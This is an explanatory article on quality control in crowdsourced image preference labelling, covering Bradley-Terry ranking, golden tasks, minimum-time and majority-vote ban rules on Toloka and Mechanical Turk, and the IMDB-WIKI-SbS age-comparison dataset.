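# Quality control in crowdsourced image preference labelling: qualification tests, golden tasks and minimum completion times

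## How crowdsourced image comparison works

Crowdsourced image comparison is a way of judging computer-generated pictures by paying many people online to choose between two at a time. Developers of image generators, programs that turn written descriptions into pictures, use the choices to rank generators against each other. They also use them to train reward models, programs that predict which picture people will prefer. Quality control here means the checks developers use to try to keep careless answers out of the data.

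The work usually runs through a platform, a website that connects people who have small tasks with people willing to do them. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, a survey by Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), calls the person who posts the tasks the *requester* and the people who do them, generally for money, the *workers*. The requester knows little about the workers' skills or motives. Requesters also can't rely on the platform, since the survey cites many studies that found platforms weak at checking quality and resisting cheats.

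### From a click to a ranking

Suppose a requester wants to rank three image generators, A, B and C (the numbers here are invented). She gives A and B the same prompt, "a red bicycle leaning against a stone wall", and each produces a picture. In a pairwise comparison, a worker sees the prompt and the two pictures side by side, then clicks on the picture they prefer. A task page usually contains several comparisons, and the worker earns a few cents for submitting the whole page.

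One click is weak evidence because the worker may be distracted or have unusual taste. The requester therefore shows the same pair to several workers and combines their answers, a step researchers call aggregation. The simplest method is a majority vote. If each worker independently has a 75 per cent chance of choosing A's picture, three votes produce a majority for A 84 per cent of the time, and five votes do so 90 per cent of the time. However, majority voting discards information. A pair that splits three to two gets the same label as a pair that splits five to nil, so the label doesn't show that two workers preferred B's picture, even though there was no reason to doubt their answers. More elaborate methods give some workers' votes more weight.

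The requester could instead ask for a score from one to ten, but workers use such scales differently. One worker may give a seven to a picture that another gives a five, and the same worker may grow stricter after fifty pictures. A comparison needs no shared scale, and small differences are easier to see side by side. However, a comparison produces a winner even when both pictures are bad, and it doesn't record how strongly the worker preferred that picture. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten pictures to 4,950 for a hundred.

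A statistical model gets round the last difficulty by turning a partial set of comparisons into one ranking. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each item a positive score p, so that

```
probability that i beats j = p_i / (p_i + p_j)
```

Suppose workers compare A with B 120 times and choose A 90 times, then compare B with C 120 times and choose B 80 times. Scores of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these counts exactly, because 6/(6+2) is 75 per cent and 2/(2+1) is about 67 per cent. Based on the same scores, A should beat C with probability 6/(6+1), or about 86 per cent, even though nobody has compared that pair. Only the ratios matter, so scores of 60, 20 and 10 would work equally well. Real counts rarely fit exactly, so a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices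 most probable.

The model assumes that a single scale of quality underlies all the choices, and this assumption matters for questions of taste. For example, three equally large groups of workers might rank three images differently, from best to worst, as A, B, C in the first group, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. A would then beat B two times in three, as would B against C and C against A. The best-fitting scores would all be equal, even though every worker had a firm favourite.

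Reward models commonly rely on the same formula, with one change. The program produces a score s for each picture and prompt, where s is the logarithm of p, and the probability that one picture beats another then depends only on the difference between their scores:

```
probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^-(s_i - s_j))
```

A score difference of about 1.1 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance that a worker will choose the higher-scoring picture. Training adjusts the program to raise the score of the picture a worker chose relative to the one they rejected. The adjustment is the same whether the worker thought hard or clicked at random, so developers care who does the labelling.

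### Careless workers and honest dissenters

Requesters worry about several kinds of bad answer, which damage the results in different ways. The earlier example of 120 comparisons between A and B, where careful workers choose A three times in four, illustrates this if careless workers supply 24 of the answers.

| What the careless workers do | Clicks for A, out of 120 | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing careless (all 120 clicks are careful) | 90 | 75% |
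| Click at random | 84 | 70% |
| Always click left, with A always on the left | 96 | 80% |
| Always click left, with B always on the left | 72 | 60% |
| Misread the task and choose the picture they like less | 78 | 65% |

Random clicking shrinks the gap between A and B but, given enough data, does not reverse their order. People who always pick one side do more harm, because they favour whichever generator's images appear there. If B always appeared on the left and left-clickers supplied more than a third of the answers, B would win. The requester can easily prevent this by shuffling the sides, so that a left-clicker does no more harm than a random clicker.

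People may misread the task even when they are working hard. Someone who thinks the question is "which picture is worse?" will consistently pick the wrong picture. More subtly, someone might judge which picture looks more like a photograph when the requester wanted to know which one matches the prompt. Shuffling the pictures doesn't correct either mistake.

The last problem is automated accounts. A simple script that clicks at random or in a fixed pattern has the effect shown in the table, except that one operator may run many accounts. Votes from those accounts are not independent, so the calculation that makes five votes more reliable than three no longer applies. Workers can also use an AI model to answer, and its answers may look attentive without reflecting any human preference. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026),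 a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland found that up to 46 per cent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, long the best-known platform of this kind, were using AI models to complete their tasks. Workers in that study were summarising text, where a chatbot saves far more effort than it would on a single click, so the figure does not apply directly to image comparison.

A worker may also look carefully at both bicycles and prefer B's, perhaps because she likes muted colours and most of the others like bright ones. The requester is paying for answers like hers, but a single such answer looks the same as a random click on B. The totals don't distinguish the two either. A's 70 per cent share in the table could come from 96 careful people and 24 random clickers, or from 120 careful people, 36 of whom prefer B. A requester who assumes the first explanation and removes workers until A's share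 returns to 75 per cent may be removing random clicks, or may be removing the real preferences of a minority.

Random clicking becomes easier to distinguish from an uncommon but consistent taste when the same person has given many answers. A worker who clicks at random disagrees with the majority about half the time, whatever the images show, and often changes their answer when shown the same pair again. A worker with a consistent minority taste disagrees only on certain kinds of image, such as bright ones, and makes the same choice when a pair is repeated. However, seeing this pattern takes a fair number of answers from each worker, and many leave after a page or two.

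### Three checks and no answer key

Requesters mostly rely on three checks, alone or together. A qualification test is one that workers must pass before receiving paid tasks. For golden tasks, the requester fixes the answers in advance and mixes the tasks in with ordinary ones to identify workers who keep getting them wrong. A minimum-time rule suspends or bans workers who finish in less than a set number of seconds.

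Qualification tests and golden tasks came from work in which answers are right or wrong. For *On the impact of predicate complexity in crowdsourced classification tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) hired workers on Toloka, then owned by the Russian internet company Yandex, to read passages and answer yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a scientific paper described a study that used an exercise video game. Workers had to answer all three items on a training page correctly before they could continue. In the main job, 34 of the 100 items in each collection of texts were golden tasks, also called control items. Workers had to maintain 100 per cent accuracy on a set of product reviews and 76 per cent on the four other collections. The researchers gathered three votes per item and paid between 9 and 21 US cents a page, aiming for $7.50 an hour.

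They could set those pass marks, and later measure how well the workers did, because they had a correct answer for every item. A perfect score on the training page evidently did not guarantee accurate work afterwards. Among workers who had to judge two conditions in a single question, median accuracy was 89 per cent on the product reviews and only 67 per cent on the rest.

A requester who asks which picture people prefer has no answer key, because the true answer is a fact about the person answering, and the requester can learn it only from that person's click. Some image questions can be partly checked. If the prompt called for two dogs and one picture shows a single dog, a worker who says that this picture matches the prompt better has probably made a mistake. A worker's judgement of whether the light on a stone wall is beautiful can't be checked this way.

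Daniel and colleagues define the quality of crowd work as how well the results meet the requester's expectations. This causes no problem for transcription or counting dogs, because the requester expects the correct answer. But when the task is a matter of taste and the requester expects people to prefer image A, an honest vote for image B counts as lower-quality work under this definition.

Golden tasks for preference need pairs that the requester believes every attentive person would judge the same way, such as a sharp photograph and a grey smear. Such a pair tests attention and gives no evidence about a worker's taste. The closer the two pictures are in quality, the more a golden task or qualification test measures agreement with the requester. A minimum-time rule doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the pictures, but the requester has to guess how long an honest comparison takes.

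### Who the workers are

If preferences differ between people, the make-up of the crowd affects the result even before quality checks remove anyone. In their 2020 study, Ramírez and colleagues found that roughly 90 per cent of Toloka's workers came from what they called Russian-speaking countries, with about 79 per cent from Russia and 10 per cent from Ukraine. A requester who accepted every worker at that time would have measured mostly the preferences of people in Russia. The researchers corrected for this by dividing workers into Russia, Ukraine and the rest of the world and taking about a third of the answers from each group. They also admitted only people who understood English, which was sensible because the task involved reading English texts, but this also changed who remained in the pool.

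Toloka's reach was wider than those shares suggest. In *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (March 2024), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism traced workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh who had labelled images on Toloka for two Russian facial recognition companies. The workers could often see which company had ordered a task but learned little about its purpose.

The Next Web cites an undated Amazon figure of more than 500,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 190 countries, but how many were active is unknown. Kauffman (2026), who was one of them, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that she turned to the platform in 2015 after an illness forced her to work from home, and came to rely on it as a full-time job. She recalls that the work appealed to single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities, who needed flexible hours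 and faced barriers to ordinary employment. People in that position would lose income if they were banned by mistake, and some may have good reasons for working unusually slowly or in short bursts.

Earlier research reviewed by Ramírez and colleagues found that the pool of active workers also changes over the day, and that a task's clarity influences who takes it up. Both are sources of selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people or answers a requester keeps differ systematically from those left out. To limit it, the team ran all versions of the question in parallel, and only between 14:00 and 21:00 Central European Time.

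### The platforms in December 2026

The marketplaces where researchers developed these checks have mostly closed or changed hands. According to IEEE Spectrum, Mechanical Turk grew out of an internal Amazon system, which Amazon opened to the public in 2005. Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. In August, Amazon announced on the site's front page that the service would close permanently on 30 September 2026, giving no reason beyond an "assessment". The Next Web reports that Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people for similar work. These newer firms tend to sell selected workforces and expert labelling, whereas Mechanical Turk offered a very large crowd tasks that paid a few cents each.

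Yandex created Toloka in 2014 to label data and train its search algorithms, according to *Взять на разметку* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Yandex had to separate its Russian business from its international one. Its Russian arm set up a new platform, Yandex Tasks, for Russian users and clients. It told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had begun moving Russian clients there in December 2023. The Toloka name stayed with the Dutch parent company, which became Nebius Group.

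In July 2024, Nebius (2024) announced a plan to shut down Toloka's old crowdsourcing platform by the end of the year. Toloka would build a new platform and rely on highly skilled contractors instead of a mass audience, and had already signed up more than 5,000 of them. In May 2025, Nebius (2025) announced an investment in Toloka led by Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's investment firm. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the deal ended Nebius's majority voting control of Toloka.

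Toloka still offers crowd labour. Its self-service agreement, in force since 2 December 2025, covers annotation and evaluation tasks and lists "crowdsourced workers" among the contractors who may perform them, alongside subject experts and AI training specialists (Toloka, 2025). The customer writes the instructions and the quality criteria. A large language model, which the agreement calls a "quality assurance LLM", reviews the results automatically before delivery, and the customer may not contact a worker to ask for corrections. A language model can check whether an answer follows the instructions, but it cannot determine a worker's real preference any better than the requester can. The agreement bars customers in Russia and Belarus, among other countries.

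Yandex Tasks serves that Russian market. On 19 November 2026, Kommersant reported, citing a source who had seen the official notice, that Yandex was suspending turnkey labelling for outside clients, in which its staff run a whole project on a client's behalf. According to the notice, the reason was a shift towards internal needs. Managers at two client companies, MWS AI and VisionLabs, confirmed that Yandex had ended their service. Yandex's press office denied that it was suspending labelling for outside customers and said that volumes had doubled every year for several years. Both accounts can be true, since clients keep direct access to the workers. Dmitry Markov, who heads VisionLabs, said that his company must now prepare its own projects, train the labellers, control quality and write the trap questions that test whether workers are paying attention.

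## Toloka's quality control rules

In 2023 Toloka's help pages described automatic checks a requester could attach to any job on its crowdsourcing platform. Toloka called its workers "Tolokers" and its golden tasks "control tasks". A job consisted of a project, which held the instructions and page design, and one or more pools, which were batches of tasks released together. For each pool the requester chose the overlap, the number of workers who answered each task.

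According to Toloka, each rule had one or more conditions and an action that followed once all the conditions held. The conditions used running statistics for each worker, such as the share of golden tasks answered correctly or the number of pages skipped in a row.

The mildest action gave the worker a "skill", a score from 0 to 100 that the requester could use to admit people to other pools or to pay them more. A suspension kept the worker out of one pool for some days. A ban kept them out of the project, or out of everything that requester posted, and could last from minutes to forever. Requesters could also reject all of a worker's answers in a pool, unless the pool accepted answers automatically. Workers could read the reason for a rejection, but only the requester saw the reason for a ban, so banned workers couldn't tell from the platform whether they had clicked too fast or disagreed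 with an answer key.

These rules were the requester's responsibility. According to its page on bans, Toloka separately ran an anti-fraud system that removed people from the whole platform for reasons such as using scripts, holding several accounts or faking their location. Toloka also offered ready-made bundles of rules. According to its list, "Elementary" set limits on earnings and skipped pages, "Basic" added golden tasks and majority vote, and only "Advanced" included a speed limit.

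### Who passes the golden-task rule

Toloka advised requesters to make each possible answer to the golden tasks correct equally often, so that someone who always clicked left would score about 50 per cent. Toloka also noted in *Improve data labeling quality with automated control tasks* that golden tasks have no effect unless the requester sets a rule that acts on the scores.

Toloka's worked example for programmers used a worker's last 10 golden answers in the project. Stripped of its formatting, the ban came down to this:

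```
if golden answers counted > 7 and per cent correct < 75:
    ban from the project for 10 days
```

The check first runs at the eighth golden answer. To pass, a worker needs at least 75 per cent correct, which means six out of eight, seven out of nine or eight out of ten. Each case allows two misses, so the rule amounts to a ban for the third miss in any ten consecutive golden answers.

Suppose there are two options and a worker clicks at random. Eight answers can turn out in 256 equally likely ways, of which 28 have exactly six right, eight have seven right and one has all eight right. The chance of passing the first check is

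```
(28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 37/256, or about 14%
```

About one in seven random clickers passes the check. A careful worker who gives the expected answer 90 per cent of the time fails it about 4 per cent of the time.

The platform then repeats the check after every new golden answer, so a worker's total chance of being banned rises as they answer more golden tasks. The table gives the share of workers banned by each point, assuming that a worker has the same chance of being right on every golden task and that one answer doesn't affect the next.

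| Chance of giving the expected answer | By 8 golden answers | By 10 | By 20 | By 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random clicking) | 85.5% | 94.5% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 47.4% | 79.9% | 92.4% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 19.8% | 30.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 6.5% |

Repeating the check removes almost every random clicker, but by the thirtieth golden task it also removes nearly a third of the workers who are 90 per cent accurate. It removes more than nine in ten of the workers whose accuracy is exactly the 75 per cent pass mark (second row), because three misses in a window of ten answers soon occur by chance. A requester who chose 75 per cent because she considered it good enough has set a much stricter standard than she probably intended.

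When the task is a matter of taste, workers in that second row may be paying full attention. Suppose a quarter of the golden pairs contain a bright picture and a muted one, and the requester has always marked the bright one as correct. Someone who studies every pair but prefers muted colours will miss about a quarter of her golden tasks and will almost certainly lose access. Requesters could notice this problem because Toloka showed them what percentage of workers had answered each golden task as expected. If many otherwise accurate workers miss the same golden pair, the fault is probably in the pair.

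Small changes to the settings matter too. In Toloka's explanation of the example, the first calculation came after seven completed golden tasks, but the settings printed beside it required more than seven. Five right out of seven is 71 per cent, so a check at seven answers would ban a worker who had made two mistakes. A worker clicking at random would then pass 6 per cent of the time, and the worker who is right 90 per cent of the time would fail 15 per cent of the time instead of 4 per cent. A requester who tolerated no mistakes would lose 57 per cent of these 90 per cent accurate workers by the eighth golden task.

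Another example was too lenient. In its tutorial on comparing images, Toloka suggested a 10-day ban for workers who had answered more than three golden tasks and got over 60 per cent of them wrong. A worker with four answers would be banned for getting at least three wrong, but someone choosing at random between two pictures has an 11 in 16 chance of avoiding that. Collecting more answers may not help, because if the platform counts all of a worker's golden answers, a random clicker's error rate settles near 50 per cent, below the limit. The same rule would work much better with five options, where a guesser is wrong 80 per cent of the time.

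### How many golden tasks a worker meets

These calculations apply only to people who reach the eighth golden task. Toloka advised in *How to check Tolokers* that golden tasks should make up at least 1 per cent of all tasks. The image-comparison tutorial called for 1 per cent in pools of more than 1,000 tasks and 10 per cent in pools of around 100.

If 1 per cent of a worker's tasks are golden, the eighth golden task arrives after about 800 tasks, or 80 pages of ten. Many people leave after a page or two, so the rule would never apply to most of them. Someone who stayed and clicked at random would submit about 790 ordinary answers before the first check.

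A requester could avoid this by setting how often workers see golden tasks separately from the share of golden tasks in the pool. Toloka's *MixerConfig*, a reference page for programmers, lists a setting for the number of golden tasks on each page. The tutorial's example had nine ordinary tasks and one golden task per page, so a worker would complete the eighth golden task after 80 tasks. However, a pool of 1,000 tasks with 1 per cent golden contains only ten golden tasks, which a worker would use up in ten pages. Requesters could also vary the rate according to how much a worker had already done, using a setting described in *TaskDistributionFunction*. For instance, two golden tasks on each of the first four pages would allow a first judgement after 40 tasks.

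According to Toloka, its quality indicator for pools set a far higher standard, rating a 30 per cent share of golden tasks per page as good and anything less as low. At that rate a worker reaches an eighth golden task after about 27 tasks, but nearly a third of the answers the requester pays for provide no new information about the images. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, by Bragg, Mausam and Weld, reported that requesters on other platforms typically gave every worker a fixed share of golden tasks, between 10 and 30 per cent, and called the practice arbitrary and wasteful.

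There is some theory on how many are enough. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied workers who estimate a number, such as a price. Each worker answers L items, of which k are golden. The golden items show how far the worker tends to guess too high or too low, and the requester subtracts that bias from the worker's other answers. If each ordinary item receives r answers, and the random error in a single answer has variance σ², the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

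```
(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)
```

Adding golden items shrinks the bracket but also shrinks r, because each worker has only L − k answers left for ordinary items. The best number of golden items is close to the square root of L. The exact formula gives nine for a worker who answers 100 items and 31 for one who answers 1,000, so the ideal share falls from 9 per cent to about 3 per cent.

Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on forecasts of American football scores, where it fitted well, and on students' guesses at the prices of household goods. For the prices, the best number of golden items was somewhat higher than predicted, but using too few reduced accuracy only slightly. They also examined a method that judges workers on their ordinary answers as well as their golden ones. It needs fewer golden items as long as its assumptions about the workers are right. When they deliberately had it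 assume, wrongly, that no worker had a consistent bias, it needed golden items for almost half of each worker's answers.

The square-root rule is a reason to consider the number of golden answers per worker, although it doesn't transfer directly to clicks on pictures, or to a requester who bans people instead of correcting for their biases. If 1 per cent of tasks are golden, a worker who stays for 100 tasks gives one golden answer, which is too few for any sensible pass mark.

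The shortage is worse for opinion tasks, such as choosing the best version of a logo, where the requester wants to hear from many different people. For these, Toloka recommended limiting how many tasks each person could do. With a limit of five pages and one golden task on each, nobody would reach the eighth golden task. On a fixed budget, sampling the tastes of more workers means having a shorter record for each one.

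### Time limits and skipped pages

Toloka's minimum-time rule applied to whole pages rather than single comparisons. Toloka's example, which assumed ten tasks per page, banned anyone who finished a page in under 10 seconds, an average of less than one second per task. A milder version suspended workers for 10 days after finishing two pages in under 20 seconds each.

Toloka told requesters to choose the limit by working out how long the page takes when someone answers at random, and to use half that time if they only wanted to stop robots. This limit is lenient, because it catches people who go faster than the requester's own random clicking but not those who click at random and take three seconds over each pair. Toloka also pointed requesters to the average completion time in the pool's statistics as a guide to how long a page takes. Using that average as the limit would be a serious mistake,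 since a large share of honest pages always fall below it.

By default, the rule in the image-comparison tutorial banned workers for one day if they finished four out of five pages in under 15 seconds each. The tutorial also suggested putting 10 to 20 simple tasks on a page, so the limit was 1.5 seconds per comparison on a 10-task page and 0.75 seconds on a 20-task page. A requester who changed the number of tasks per page without changing the limit would unintentionally make the rule stricter or more lenient. Requiring several fast pages before a ban gives some protection to honest workers, who can be quick when one picture is clearly better.

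The requester also set a maximum time for each page, after which the platform passed unfinished tasks to someone else. Toloka warned that if this limit was too short, workers would not complete the tasks or be paid for them. That risk is greatest for people who work slowly or with interruptions, like the workers with disabilities and caring duties whom Kauffman described.

Toloka treated skipping pages as an indirect sign of poor quality, reasoning that some workers picked out the easy ones and earned the same as people who did whatever they were given. In Toloka's example, a worker who skipped 10 pages in a row was banned from the project for 10 days. Workers could avoid the ban by skipping nine pages, answering one and starting again. A conscientious worker who skipped pages of nearly identical pictures because she had no preference between them would look the same as someone picking out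 easy pages.

### Majority vote

A requester without golden tasks could treat the most popular answer as correct and ban workers who often disagreed with it. Toloka's *Majority vote* advised against this rule for tasks that have no right answer, and one of its two examples was "Which image do you like best?" Yet the image-comparison preset switched the rule on by default, and Toloka recommended that preset for finding out which interface design users like best.

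The default settings collected three answers per pair, counted any two matching answers as correct, and banned workers for a day if they were correct on less than 40 per cent of tasks. Suppose the whole project compares a generator that makes bright pictures with one that makes muted pictures, and most workers choose the bright one 90 per cent of the time. A worker who always prefers the muted picture agrees with the majority only when at least one of the other two workers happens to choose it as well:

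```
1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%
```

She is well below 40 per cent and gets banned. A random clicker does much better. The other two workers agree with each other 82 per cent of the time, and he then matches them half the time. In the remaining 18 per cent they split, so his own vote creates the majority:

```
(0.82 × 0.5) + 0.18 = 59%
```

In this case the default rule expels the attentive worker with unusual taste and keeps the one who isn't looking.

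The rule also takes effect late, because the platform can't calculate a majority until every worker assigned to the task has answered. After a temporary ban expired, the platform reset the worker's record.

The tutorial's last step was to combine the answers using the Dawid-Skene model, a statistical method from 1979. Liu and colleagues explain that methods of this kind score workers by how well they agree with each other, on the assumption that the majority is usually correct. The answers of a worker who disagreed with the others but escaped the ban might therefore still count for less.

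### What happens to a banned worker's answers

Toloka warned on several of its help pages that a ban only stopped future work, and that a banned worker's earlier answers still counted unless the requester rejected them or had someone else redo them. If each page has one golden task and each pair gets three answers, a worker who clicks at random and is caught at the first check has already supplied a third of the votes on each of 72 ordinary pairs.

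To reject those answers, the requester had to turn on manual review when setting up the pool, and then had up to 21 days to inspect the work. A rule could also reject answers automatically. The example in Toloka's *GoldenSetIncorrectAnswersRate* rejected all of a worker's answers in the pool if at least 40 per cent of the last five golden answers were wrong, so two misses were enough. A worker who is right 90 per cent of the time has an 8 per cent chance of missing at least two of her first five golden tasks, and one who clicks at random has a 19 per cent chance of missing fewer than two.

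A rule could instead send the banned worker's tasks to somebody else. According to Toloka's *Recompletion of assignments*, the platform did this by adding one to the overlap, the number of answers each affected task needed. The requester paid for the extra answers. Toloka warned against combining the rule with dynamic overlap, which lets the platform decide how many answers to collect, because the rule would raise the maximum overlap. Toloka recommended redoing the work to requesters who wanted answers "only from honest Tolokers", which assumes that people who break a rule are dishonest.

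Whether the requester keeps, removes or redoes banned workers' answers can change the result for preference data. Suppose 120 honest answers include 84 for generator A and 36 for generator B, so A has 70 per cent. Golden tasks that favour A's style then lead to bans for workers who gave 18 of the votes for B. If the requester keeps their answers, A still has 70 per cent. If she removes them, A has 84 out of 102, or 82 per cent. If she has them redone by workers who choose A at that same rate, A again ends up with about 82 per cent, but the total is still 120, so the count doesn't show that any opinions were lost.

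Removing those 18 answers would have been right if they had come from random clickers. Toloka let the requester download the results with or without banned workers' answers, so she could compare the two files to see how far the bans moved the ranking. If the ranking changed a lot, she would have reason to check which golden tasks those workers missed.

### The current platform

Toloka's current self-service platform relies mainly on a language model, rather than on quality control rules, to check results. According to Toloka's *Describe your data goal. The agent builds the rest*, an AI agent designs the project from the requester's description, and the requester then completes a few tasks to calibrate the language model that reviews the results. Human review is optional. Preference labelling is one of the advertised uses, and the platform also supports side-by-side comparisons of models.

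Toloka says that several workers can still validate the same task by majority vote on its new platform, and that requesters can review the audience filters and quality control method for each stage of a project. Its public descriptions of the platform do not mention golden tasks, minimum completion times or limits on skipping. Toloka may still run such checks without showing them to requesters, but requesters can't count on having the settings documented in 2023.

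Toloka reports that the language model catches failures with 89.1 per cent accuracy. The figure doesn't show how many good answers the model wrongly flags, or whether it does as well on preferences as on tasks with a correct answer.

Toloka has also changed how it treats flagged answers. Under the old rules, workers lost access if they disagreed with the key too often. *Expert human data is now available to all* explains that on the new platform, answers that fall short go back for revision until they meet the requester's standard. This makes sense for a faulty transcription, but for a choice between two pictures, the outcome depends on what the requester has asked the model to check. An honest minority choice can pass if the model checks that the worker gave a reason that fits the pictures. But if the model has learned from the requester's sample answers which picture should win, the worker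 may have to change her vote to pass.

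## Comparing ages in photographs, where the right answer is known

Golden tasks are easiest to study when the requester can look up every answer. Pavlichenko and Ustalov, two researchers at Yandex, which then owned Toloka, ran such a job and released the data. *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (2021) describes the job, in which workers looked at photographs of two faces and chose the older person ("SbS" stands for side by side). The researchers made their golden tasks from pairs with a large known difference in age. Later requesters used this method for generated images, where there is no true answer.

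Pavlichenko and Ustalov wanted to test aggregation methods, but the open datasets available to them were small. The largest they listed had 491 items and 13,856 comparisons. Age was a convenient substitute for taste because workers judge it by eye and researchers can check the final ranking against recorded ages.

The photographs came from IMDB-WIKI, a collection of faces from the film site IMDb and Wikipedia. For every age from 10 to 70, the researchers took 75 photographs of men or boys and 75 of women or girls, for a total of 9,150. They then drew 250,249 pairs at random, about 0.6 per cent of all possible pairs, so each photograph appeared in 55 comparisons on average. The 4,091 workers judged about 61 ordinary pairs each and finished in six hours.

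Only one worker judged each pair. This let the researchers cover more pairs for the same money, but it meant they could not take a majority vote or measure inter-annotator agreement. The golden tasks were therefore the main evidence of whether a worker was paying attention.

### The checks

Pavlichenko and Ustalov admitted only workers in the top half of Toloka's ratings who had listed English as a language they spoke. According to Yandex's *side by side*, a guide to running comparison tasks on Toloka, requesters could restrict a job to a percentage of top-rated workers, though this could slow the job down. The filter was applied before workers saw any faces, so the released data can't be used to determine how the lower half would have done.

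Each page held three ordinary comparisons and one golden task in random order. The 200 golden pairs all showed people more than 20 years apart in age, and workers who failed them lost access to the job. The researchers did not report how many mistakes led to a block or how many workers they blocked.

A quarter of all answers were therefore to golden tasks. With about 20 pages per worker, a typical worker answered about 20 golden tasks, roughly twice as many as Liu and colleagues' square-root rule would suggest for a job of this length. A worker reached the eighth golden task after 24 ordinary comparisons, far sooner than under Toloka's 1 per cent setting.

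People who look at two faces 20 years apart in age should rarely disagree about which is older. A worker who repeatedly picks the younger face has probably clicked carelessly or misread the question, so blocking that worker removes bad answers without excluding someone for having unusual taste.

The researchers also blocked workers who skipped more than ten pages. Workers could choose only "left" or "right" for each pair, because some aggregation methods can't handle a "don't know" answer and dishonest workers might overuse it. A worker who couldn't tell which face was older had to guess or skip the whole page, including any easy pairs on it.

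The last check was a minimum time of four seconds "for task completion", which could mean one comparison or a page of four. Toloka's speed rule measured whole pages, so the minimum more likely applied to a page. In that case, workers needed to spend only one second per comparison. If it applied to each comparison, a page had to take at least 16 seconds, which is close to the average of 23 seconds and would probably have caught many honest workers.

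Workers chose the left picture 125,302 times and the right picture 124,947 times. Shuffling the pairs should produce a roughly even split, but an even split doesn't show that every worker looked at the pictures. Workers who clicked at random would also produce one, and workers who always clicked left could cancel out those who always clicked right.

### What the rankings recovered

Pavlichenko and Ustalov combined the answers into a ranking from oldest to youngest and scored it with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG measures how close a ranking comes to the best possible one, giving most weight to the first places. A perfect ranking scores 1. NDCG@100 counts only the first 100 places.

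The Bradley-Terry model scored 0.859. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, scored 0.803 when the researchers treated each judgement as a link. A random order scored 0.490, and the correct order reversed scored about zero.

The score of 0.859 covers only the Bradley-Terry model's top 100 photographs, ignoring the other 9,050, and does not mean that 86 per cent of the pairs were in the right order. The scores for the random and reversed orders suggest that each photograph counted for its age minus ten. If so, the model's top 100 had a weighted average age of about 61 or 62, whereas a perfect top 100 would have consisted entirely of 70-year-olds.

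The researchers then ranked each ten-year age band separately and scored the first ten places, with much worse results.

| Age band | Bradley-Terry | PageRank | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 0.358 | 0.352 | 0.507 |
| 20–30 | 0.461 | 0.682 | 0.501 |
| 30–40 | 0.622 | 0.528 | 0.547 |
| 40–50 | 0.436 | 0.629 | 0.517 |
| 50–60 | 0.681 | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| 60–70 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.577 |

Bradley-Terry did worse than random order in four of the six bands, and PageRank in two. Pavlichenko and Ustalov offered two explanations: people find it harder to compare faces within a band than across bands, and the comparisons within a band do not link all its photographs together, so the Bradley-Terry model can't place them on a common scale.

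The second explanation is plausible in a slightly different form. A band contains 1,650 photographs, and each is compared about ten times with others in the same band. That is usually enough to link them all, but the Bradley-Terry model can give a photograph a finite best score only if it loses at least once, because raising the score of one that never loses always improves the fit. Even if workers answered by flipping coins, about a dozen photographs in each band would never lose, which is enough to fill the top ten.

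Ten places are also a small sample. If each photograph counts for its age minus the youngest age in the band, the score of a random order typically varies by about 0.11 between shuffles. The lowest Bradley-Terry score, 0.358, is therefore weak evidence that the method did worse than guessing, although it clearly didn't do well.

### Easy golden pairs and harder ordinary ones

The first explanation fits other research on judging age. In a pilot study reported in *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (2015), 20 willing workers made 4,000 age comparisons, and their error rate rose as the age difference shrank. The researchers treated these as honest mistakes caused by ambiguous pictures, and simulated careless workers separately by adding random answers.

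Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Facial Age by Posterior of Age Comparisons*, measured the effect with 30 volunteers and a different set of photographs. When the volunteers guessed a person's age directly, they came within three years only 43 per cent of the time. When they compared two faces, they were right 85 per cent of the time at a gap of five years and over 95 per cent of the time at gaps above ten. The researchers fitted this curve to the results:

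```
chance of choosing the older face = 1 / (1 + e^(-0.36 × age gap in years))
```

The curve is the reward-model formula from earlier, with 0.36 times a person's age as the score. It can be applied to Pavlichenko and Ustalov's ordinary tasks because they used the same number of photographs for every age and paired them at random.

| Recorded age gap | Share of ordinary pairs | Accuracy predicted by the curve |
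|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | No right answer |
| 1–5 years | 15.6% | 73% |
| 6–10 years | 14.2% | 94% |
| 11–20 years | 24.5% | 99% |
| More than 20 years, as in every golden pair | 44.1% | Over 99.9% |

The last figure is too optimistic because the curve doesn't account for slips of the finger. Still, an attentive worker should almost never fail a golden task, so these tasks are good tests of attention but poor tests of skill. A worker who could tell who was older only when the gap exceeded 20 years, and guessed otherwise, would pass every golden task but get only about 72 per cent of the ordinary pairs right, excluding those with no age gap. A worker who matched the volunteers would get about 95 per cent of those pairs right, but the two workers' golden scores would look the same.

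In this job, 44 per cent of the ordinary pairs were as easy as the golden ones, so golden-task accuracy indicated how well workers did on at least those pairs. That share would be much smaller in a comparison of two good image generators, whose pictures are often close in quality.

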